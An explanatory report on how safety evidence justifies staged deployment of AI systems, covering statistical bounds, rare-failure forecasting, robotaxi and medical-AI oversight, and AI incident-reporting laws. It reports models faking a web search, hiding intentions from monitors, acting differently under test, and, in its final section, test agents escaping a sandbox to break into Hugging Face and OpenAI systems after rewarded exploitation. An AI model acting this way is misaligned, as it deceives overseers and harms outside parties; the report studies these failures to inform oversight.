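The table also shows how much the result depends on the prior. For a horizon 100 times as long as the past record, 95% confidence in the result requires almost 95% confidence at the start. A developer that wants to go straight from a million tasks to a billion must therefore be about 95% sure, before looking at the clean record, that the agent has no dangerous fault.

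Bishop and colleagues think such confidence is plausible for simple machines in controlled places, such as an autonomous crane in a factory with an independent monitor that can stop it. They don't expect it for cars sold to the public. For those, they suggest claiming only that the failure rate is probably below some small bound, which can support early testing. For example, an assessor who is 80% confident in a suitable bound, and wants 90% confidence of no mishap, can allow up to three times as much further use as there has been so far. A company could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 vehicle-months without a mishap would support another 39, or about four months with nine cars.

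An honest prior for a general-purpose AI agent that could be misaligned may belong near the bottom of the table. The method also stops working after the first mishap, because a mishap proves that the system had a fault. Bishop and colleagues accept this limitation for early use, when even one serious accident would be alarming. Later, even an acceptably safe system will occasionally fail, so the assessor will need a different method.

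### Koopman's objection

The engineer Philip Koopman argues in *SCSC Talk* (2022) that this kind of bootstrapping for self-driving cars exposes other road users to undue risk, whether the case for safety rests on failure-free mileage alone or on a prior belief that the car is "probably perfect". He thinks phased releases of software updates have the same problem. His *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) concludes that "safety testing" without a driver in the car is unsafe, even with bootstrapping.

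A clean first month does nothing for the people who shared the road with the car during that month. At that stage, their protection depends almost entirely on whether the assessor's prior was right. The inventors of confidence bootstrapping calculate how large that early risk can be in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, but thinks the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if that claim is mistaken. The upper bound on the risk of the next use is

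$$0.99 \times 10^{-9} + 0.01 \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-5}$$

or about 10,000 times the claimed rate. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so tightening the claim to one in a trillion would make practically no difference. Clean use does reduce the doubt, but slowly. Starting from 80% confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000, an assessor needs 1,000 clean uses before believing that the risk is below even 1 in 10,000.

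Koopman would base each expansion on the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. An event that contradicted this argument would presumably stop the expansion even if nobody was hurt, whereas a simple count of accidents would not include it.

Bishop and colleagues' method is still useful because it requires a developer to calculate the risk of each stage instead of relying on confidence from the previous one. It doesn't determine who should bear that risk. If the server agent's worst failure is an outage, its first customers can decide whether to accept the risk. Koopman's objection is much stronger if the agent could damage systems belonging to people who never agreed to use it.

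### Forecasting failures before they happen

The calculations so far treat every task as a pass or a fail, which wastes information. A language model's answers are partly random, so evaluators can give it the same request many times and measure how close it came to failing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this with 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

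In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these hidden probabilities to predict failures that nobody has yet seen. They take a few hundred queries, measure the probability that each one produces the harmful behaviour, and look at how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the sample grows, then extend that trend to larger samples.

The invented figures below illustrate the principle. The third column is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of harm, so it gets smaller as harm becomes more likely.

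| Number of queries | Chance of harm from the riskiest query | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001% | 16 |
| 100 | 0.03% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 14% | 2 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 37% | 1 |

Each tenfold increase in queries halves the number in the third column. An evaluator who has tested only 1,000 queries, and probably seen no harmful answer to most of them, can extend this pattern to predict that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will produce harm more than a third of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores on the scale $-\ln(-\ln p)$, where such patterns become linear. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line in many cases.

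They tested the method mainly on whether Anthropic's Claude models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their sample sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores did worse, with forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

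Jones and colleagues mostly forecast the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because calculating this takes little compute. Their deployments were at most a thousand times as large as their test sets, while popular models receive billions of queries. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they didn't examine what happens when users start asking for different things.

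Later work suggests this last point is important. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example they chose to illustrate a large error.

Extrapolating from test data to forecast rare failures works only if the trend stays straight far beyond that data and the test set includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million triggers a failure, a test set of a million will probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. If ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare kind, no method can use them to predict the failures it causes. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore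 propose training the model itself so that its failures follow a predictable trend. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

Angell and colleagues estimate the underlying probabilities from fewer answers. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth. This technique, called importance sampling, let them estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also reliably predicted the worst risks in 70% of a collection of reworded requests using estimates from the other 30%.

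Another approach breaks one rare event into several more common ones. If 1 answer in 10 is somewhat bad, 1 in 10 of those is worse, and 1 in 10 of those is severe, then 1 answer in 1,000 is severe. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this principle in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to search, with as few as 200 evaluations, for prompts that make models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. However, they draw the prompts from an artificial distribution and warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

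Such methods can also return zero when the true probability is not zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger an event often found none for the rarest events, so they estimated the probability as zero. A competing method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor worried about catastrophe may prefer the overestimates.

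Forecasting can help evaluators use a small test to estimate risk in much larger deployments when they can name the failure in advance, measure how close the model comes to it, and test the right kinds of input. It is little help in predicting a catastrophe that nobody has thought of, or one whose trigger is unlike anything in the test set.

### What the calculations assume

Extrapolating from a failure-free record requires the system and the conditions of use to stay the same, the uses to be independent, and somebody to notice any failures. AI developers will often find it hard to meet any of these requirements.

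A new model version weakens the case that the system is still the same. Each of Anthropic's four Mythos versions had about two months to build up a record. If every update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, there is an 11% chance that at least one of twelve updates will do so. Clean tasks completed before an update are no evidence about a fault that came with it. Bishop and colleagues would let a developer carry the old record over if the developer could show convincingly that the change did not reduce safety. This is difficult to show for a retrained model, which may behave differently in ways that nobody intended.

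OpenAI has measured how well evidence from one model version predicts the behaviour of the next. Researchers took conversations that users had held with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But for GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would not change.

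The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The error came mainly from differences between the simulated setting and the real one, not from changes in what users asked. A difference in the surrounding software can therefore make a prediction inaccurate even when the model and the requests closely match those in real use.

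Conditions also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more within a single release than between successive releases, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. In one of Angell and colleagues' examples, a small change in the wording of a request for ways to demean someone raised the chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to more than 1 in 1,000. Attackers search for such phrasings, so a failure that ordinary users would meet once in a billion tasks can become routine after someone publishes the trigger. A model can also change the conditions itself, by behaving differently when it detects a test.

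The rule of three treats every task as independent evidence, but a million tasks may include far fewer independent ones. Suppose 200 customers each give the server agent 5,000 nearly identical tasks. The developer then has evidence from only 200 situations, and the bound becomes 3/200, so the agent could fail in up to 1.5% of customers' situations, or at 1,500 firms if it had 100,000 customers.

Dependence also means that failures can happen together. Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare, which is reasonable for cars that crash one at a time. But copies of an AI model share the same weights, so a faulty update to widely used software could cause all of them to make the same mistake at about the same time. Society can absorb 3,000 failures spread over a billion tasks much more easily than 3,000 at once.

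Finally, the $3/n$ bound assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction $d$ of failures, the upper bound rises to $3/(dn)$. Reviewers who catch 80% of failures and find none in a million tasks can exclude failure rates above 3.75 per million. If they caught only 6%, the usual estimate for the share of drug reactions reported to regulators, the bound would be 50 per million. If nobody knows $d$, the record provides no bound.

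Automated reviewers don't remove this difficulty. Angell and colleagues warn that AI judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm they don't detect. Williams and colleagues' graders often rely on a model's written reasoning, which future models may make less legible or use to hide their intentions. Some failures also take time to appear. If the server agent leaves a backdoor into a customer's network, the task will appear failure-free until someone uses it. Reviewers might catch the problem earlier by looking for lesser events that precede it, but they would need to know which ones.

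## What has staged release taught about self-driving cars and medical AI?

Self-driving cars are the fullest example of AI that governments have allowed into public use in stages. Companies test the cars with a human at the wheel, then without one, and then sell rides. Regulators can intervene at any step. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, but it has learned much less about how they perform once hospitals use them.

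### State permits and federal crash reports

California has allowed companies to test self-driving cars with a safety driver since 2014 and without one since 2018. On 28 April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made the sequence compulsory. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. For heavy trucks, each requirement is 500,000 miles. A separate agency, the Public Utilities Commission, licenses companies to carry passengers.

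These distances are too short to demonstrate safety. By the rule of three, a company that drove all 100,000 miles without an injury crash could still have a true rate of 30 per million miles. That is about eight times the rate for human drivers in the cities where Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, operates.

Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case, which companies must now submit with their applications. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the safety case must cover at least 14 safety areas. The DMV can bring in outside experts to assess it, and must find that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define. Companies must submit new evidence and get a modified permit for seven kinds of change, including new days of operation. This partly answers Carpenter and Ezell's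 objection that an AI system doesn't stay the same after approval.

Few companies have reached the last step. By June 2026, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver, six had received permits to test without a driver, and three had received permits for driverless commercial service, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

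The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relies on postmarket surveillance. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds afterwards. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes the current version, in force since June 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or a crash involving a driverless vehicle requires a tow. It must report less serious driverless crashes monthly, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless car struck another vehicle.

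The previous version of the federal crash-reporting order gave companies one day to report the worst crashes and covered every driverless crash, however small. NHTSA relaxed it because its staff often didn't follow up for several days, and because most companies contacted the agency immediately about notable crashes. In 2026 NHTSA asked to extend the reporting requirement by three years. California will require the same crash reports even if the federal order ends.

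The federal reports include crashes but not miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which covers every company that files these reports, could therefore compare types of crash but not crash rates. Taking mileage from another source can produce a misleading rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the human rate for police-reported crashes, but its incidents came from many places and included near misses, while its mileage came only from California. California's new rules require companies to report both crashes and miles.

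### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, voluntarily publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of people driving passenger vehicles in the same counties and on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Location matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's routes in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

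| Worst outcome of the crash | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The rates and percentages come from Waymo. The crash counts are calculated from them, and the intervals are the standard ones for counts of that size, treating the human rate as exact. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because nobody knows exactly how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo adjusts the human rate using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

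The result has also been stable. When Waymo's researchers first made this comparison, at 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes. The newest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and reports the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. That still holds at 271.3 million miles, with 15 such injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. Waymo's advantage is much smaller in rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against 169, although these include cases where a human driver hit the Waymo car.

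More severe outcomes took longer to measure. Over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, human drivers would have had only one or two crashes with a serious injury, so having none would have been weak evidence of safety. Over the distance Waymo has now driven, human drivers would have had 58. Waymo has had three, which is very strong evidence that its cars have a lower rate of these crashes.

Waymo says even this distance is too short for a statistically significant comparison of fatality rates, and it doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Self-driving companies together had reported two deaths to NHTSA by June 2026, according to the California State Assembly.

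The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses this. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent car models.

Waymo's crash figures combine every version of its software, so they describe the service's average record, not the current version's. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and later uses the crash figures to check that process. This resembles conditional approval, except that Waymo itself decides whether to release each version.

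### The school buses

A Waymo software update in August 2025 showed that a new version can introduce a fault. The company's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

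The fault affected all 3,067 vehicles with the software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. It formally recalled the software in December.

None of these incidents caused a collision, so the federal crash-reporting order did not cover them. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency's investigation, which began on 17 October. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing, and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, then wrote to ask whether Waymo would comply and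 whether it had a fix.

Crash reporting worked much better after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child, who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle, suffered minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report five days later, and the agency opened an investigation the day it received that report, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

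Violations near school buses continued after the software update. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children, then asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from federal accident investigators, notes that five other vehicles passed the bus.

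In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, since most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). In the January incident, the car had stopped, then broke the law because a person gave it the wrong answer. This suggests that correcting how the software handled blocked buses may have left other causes in place. It also shows a weakness in the common proposal to have a person approve an AI system's risky actions.

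Waymo has dealt with two other faults by limiting where its cars drive. In spring 2026 it found that the cars might slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. In June it recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a fix. These limits reduced the danger quickly and let the rest of the service continue.

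### Cruise

California's regulators had no comparable middle option in 2023 for Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In August, days after the state let Cruise expand its paid service to all hours, its cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could legally suspend or revoke Cruise's permit but not restrict it, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet. The 2026 rules let the DMV order such a cut, or limit a company's hours, area or weather conditions.

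On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocked them into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. When Cruise showed the DMV a video of the crash, it reportedly paused the video before the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service and closed it.

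The fines were small for a company of that size, and losing the permit did far more damage. Because regulators could suspend the permit, California took the cars off the road within weeks, without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault.

But the DMV could use that power well only if it knew what had happened. The first part of the video showed the car stopping after a human driver had put it in an impossible position. The part Cruise left out showed a serious fault in how the car behaved after a collision. Regulators could eventually learn the truth because the crash had happened on a public street and had a victim. They would have been less likely to discover a misleading account of an event that only the company had recorded.

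Minor incidents are easier to miss. San Francisco's transport authority warned in January 2023 that emergency calls probably covered only a fraction of robotaxi stalls, because most of the reported stops happened late at night with few witnesses. The DMV knew of such stops only from social media and the news. Companies must now report each stop, how long the car was stuck, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

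### AI in medicine

The FDA has authorised more than 1,240 AI-enabled medical devices, most of them within about three years, according to American Hospital Association figures in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Typical uses include finding signs of disease in scans and predicting which patients will get worse. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. Without a plan, nobody has committed to a particular way of monitoring a device, though someone may still be monitoring it.

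A medical AI device can become less accurate even if its software never changes. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three causes. A hospital may start to see different patients or buy a new scanner, so the device receives unfamiliar data. A disease may become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. Or the relationship between the data and the diagnosis may change, for example when doctors adopt new guidelines.

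One proposal is to monitor a medical AI device in two steps. Analysts first compare recent patient data with data from before release, using a statistical test that limits the rate of false alarms. If the data have changed, they test whether the device's accuracy has fallen by more than an agreed amount. Software can do much of the first step. The second requires correct diagnoses to compare with the device's answers, and those diagnoses may arrive months later or never.

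Suppose a device that reads breast scans used to find 90% of cancers and now finds 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, analysts would need about 680 confirmed cancers from before the change and 680 from after. If 5 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, finding 680 cancers takes 136,000 scans. A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year would need nearly 14 years to collect that many scans. Meanwhile, the device would miss an extra 5 cancers in every 100, and each miss would look like one a human radiologist could also make.

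Reports from doctors are unlikely to fill the gap. Device makers must report harms to the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. The hospital association complains that MAUDE's only categories are malfunction, injury and death, with no details on risks specific to AI. A report may not show whether a device failed because of a broken part, an unusual patient or a gradual loss of accuracy. Doctors may also never suspect that the device caused the harm, as happened with the drug rofecoxib.

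In late 2025 the FDA asked how it should monitor medical AI devices and received more than 100 comments, which MedTech Dive summarises. Manufacturers wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules for quality control and complaints. Hospitals and surgeons wanted more monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it, because many hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff. Patients asked for public results and for measures of harms that the usual reports leave out, such as extra appointments, unnecessary tests and distress.

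Changes in patients and equipment can reduce the accuracy even of "locked" models, which don't update themselves. This weakens one manufacturers' association's argument that locked models may need no monitoring after release. The hospitals have a better argument, because the breast-scan example shows that a single hospital often can't collect enough cases. Manufacturers can't do the monitoring alone either, since hospitals hold the records of who turned out to be ill. The FDA is researching a way to evaluate devices across several hospitals using patient data from each, much as its Sentinel System does for drugs.

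### Why driving was easier to learn from

Waymo's record is informative partly because miles are easy to count. A developer that hosts a general-purpose AI model can count the tasks it performs just as precisely, but tasks vary much more than miles do. An injury crash is about three and a half times as likely per human-driven mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and Waymo can adjust for that. Nobody has a similar way to adjust for the difference between a request for a poem and an instruction to reconfigure a hospital's servers. The developer could still calculate a useful incident rate for one type of task at a time. Developers of open-weight models can't do this because they can't count the tasks.

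Police records also gave Waymo an existing human benchmark to compare its cars with. Some uses of general-purpose AI could have a human benchmark too, but someone would first have to collect the data. For example, companies could record how often human administrators accidentally delete data or cause an outage, and compare those rates with the server agent's. There is no human benchmark for abilities that people don't have, such as searching thousands of programs for security flaws in a day.

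Car crashes happen in one place and usually leave visible damage, so outsiders can report them. School officials could document Waymo's cars breaking the law even when the cars hit nothing. Failures of general-purpose AI are mostly harder for outsiders to observe. An AI agent's mistakes often leave traces only in logs that the developer or its customer controls. A stolen password may cause harm months later at a different company, and a misaligned agent might conceal what it had done. Regulators would therefore have to depend on candid reporting even more than they did with Cruise.

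All of Waymo's cars had the school-bus fault at once, but each encounter with a bus was a separate event. Because Waymo owns its whole fleet, it could change the software in every car within 12 days. Developers of hosted models have similar control over their own servers, as Anthropic showed when it suspended Fable 5 within a day. They lose that control when they publish a model's weights, or if an agent copies itself to a computer they can't reach.

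## What do AI incident reports capture, and what do they miss?

Regulators usually find out about a frontier model's failures only if its developer tells them, so governments have begun to require incident reports. An incident report is a record, sent to an authority or database, of a harm or near miss involving an AI system. The American laws cover little besides injury, death and disaster. None required a report when OpenAI models being tested broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

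### When a developer must report

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect a year later. All three apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and all three require a report of any "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds, and the other two states use almost the same words:

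- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

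A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

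These definitions leave out some serious events. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the theft unless it leads to death or injury. If a model escapes control and causes $500 million of damage without hurting anyone, the developer probably doesn't have to report that either. Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone is harmed.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | When it applies |
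|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | The four events above | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The same four | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers | The same four | 72 hours | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | From 1 January 2027 |
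| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death; serious harm to health or property; violations of fundamental rights | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Probably from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | The AI Office | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |

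California, New York and Illinois all require a developer that discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident, which the state may cut to 48 hours, starts when the developer discovers the incident. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, starts its 72-hour deadline as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't put off a report until it has finished investigating. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same rule, and also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028.

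The public will see very little of these reports because all three states exempt them from public-records laws, though officials may share them with other parts of government. Each state will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois. Members of the public can also submit reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the portal for doing so in California. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

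Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to monitor those systems once they are in use. Article 73 requires the same companies to report serious incidents. The act as adopted in 2024 gives them up to 15 days, or 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The threshold for reporting is far lower than in the American laws, since a single death or a violation of fundamental rights can be enough.

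In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the act, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that some other high-risk systems have until 2028. The postponement doesn't formally apply to Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. But the postponed chapter determines which systems count as high-risk, so the reporting duty will probably have little practical effect until the new dates.

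Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, as the Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance on the high-risk rules. A code of practice supplies the details. Developers don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

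The code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. According to BCLP, a law firm, developers have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is injured. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025) summary, a report must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must also watch the press, research papers and incident databases for cases it has missed.

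The July legislation also gave the AI Office a larger role. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office alone will supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and that it will receive reports of serious incidents. It could then compare reports about a model with reports about the products its developer builds on it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

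In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model. It had switched off their usual safety filters to measure their full ability and put them in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack anyone else.

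Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. It knew that an AI agent had carried out the attack but not whose agent it was. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, recalls that many experts assumed a foreign government was responsible. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own tests until days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and said so publicly the following week.

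Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises a technical report that OpenAI published in August, which showed that the first accounts had been incomplete. Around late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. The agents then ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, and a user's account on a service that OpenAI did not name.

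On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's agents broke into part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets. If OpenAI had recognised on the 16th that the earlier attack was its agents' work, it could have halted its tests before this happened. A rule requiring developers to check promptly whether an unexplained AI attack was theirs could have helped, even though the first victim had already defended itself.

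OpenAI also found a possible cause. During one training run, agents had increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when their tools didn't work, and the training process had sometimes rewarded them for it. Hugging Face could not have discovered this from its own records. Causes like this are the most valuable information an incident report can contain, because other developers may be making the same mistake.

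*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. There were no known deaths or injuries and no sign of damage near $1 billion, so only the deception trigger could have applied. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED says the exclusion covers the evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't. It is harder to say whether a model that breaks through a barrier has "deceived" anyone, and a law on frontier AI shouldn't depend on that question in a case this serious.

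Bailey adds that the incident would not have triggered a report in New York or Illinois either. Neither state's law was in force yet, but both use the same four triggers, so a similar attack in 2027 would probably also go unreported.

California has another way to learn about such problems. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI could have described its agents' behaviour in such a summary. But the developer makes the assessment itself, and three months is a long interval, given that less than two months passed between the first unauthorised internet use that OpenAI is known to have noticed and the attack on Hugging Face.

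OpenAI did not comment to KQED, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. Later, in August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. Other state attorneys general also asked the company to preserve documents.

Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing before release. In July, KQED had listed Meta among the companies that had disclosed no such incidents, along with Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers, and warned that their silence did not prove they had had none. Meta's disclosure soon afterwards supports that warning.

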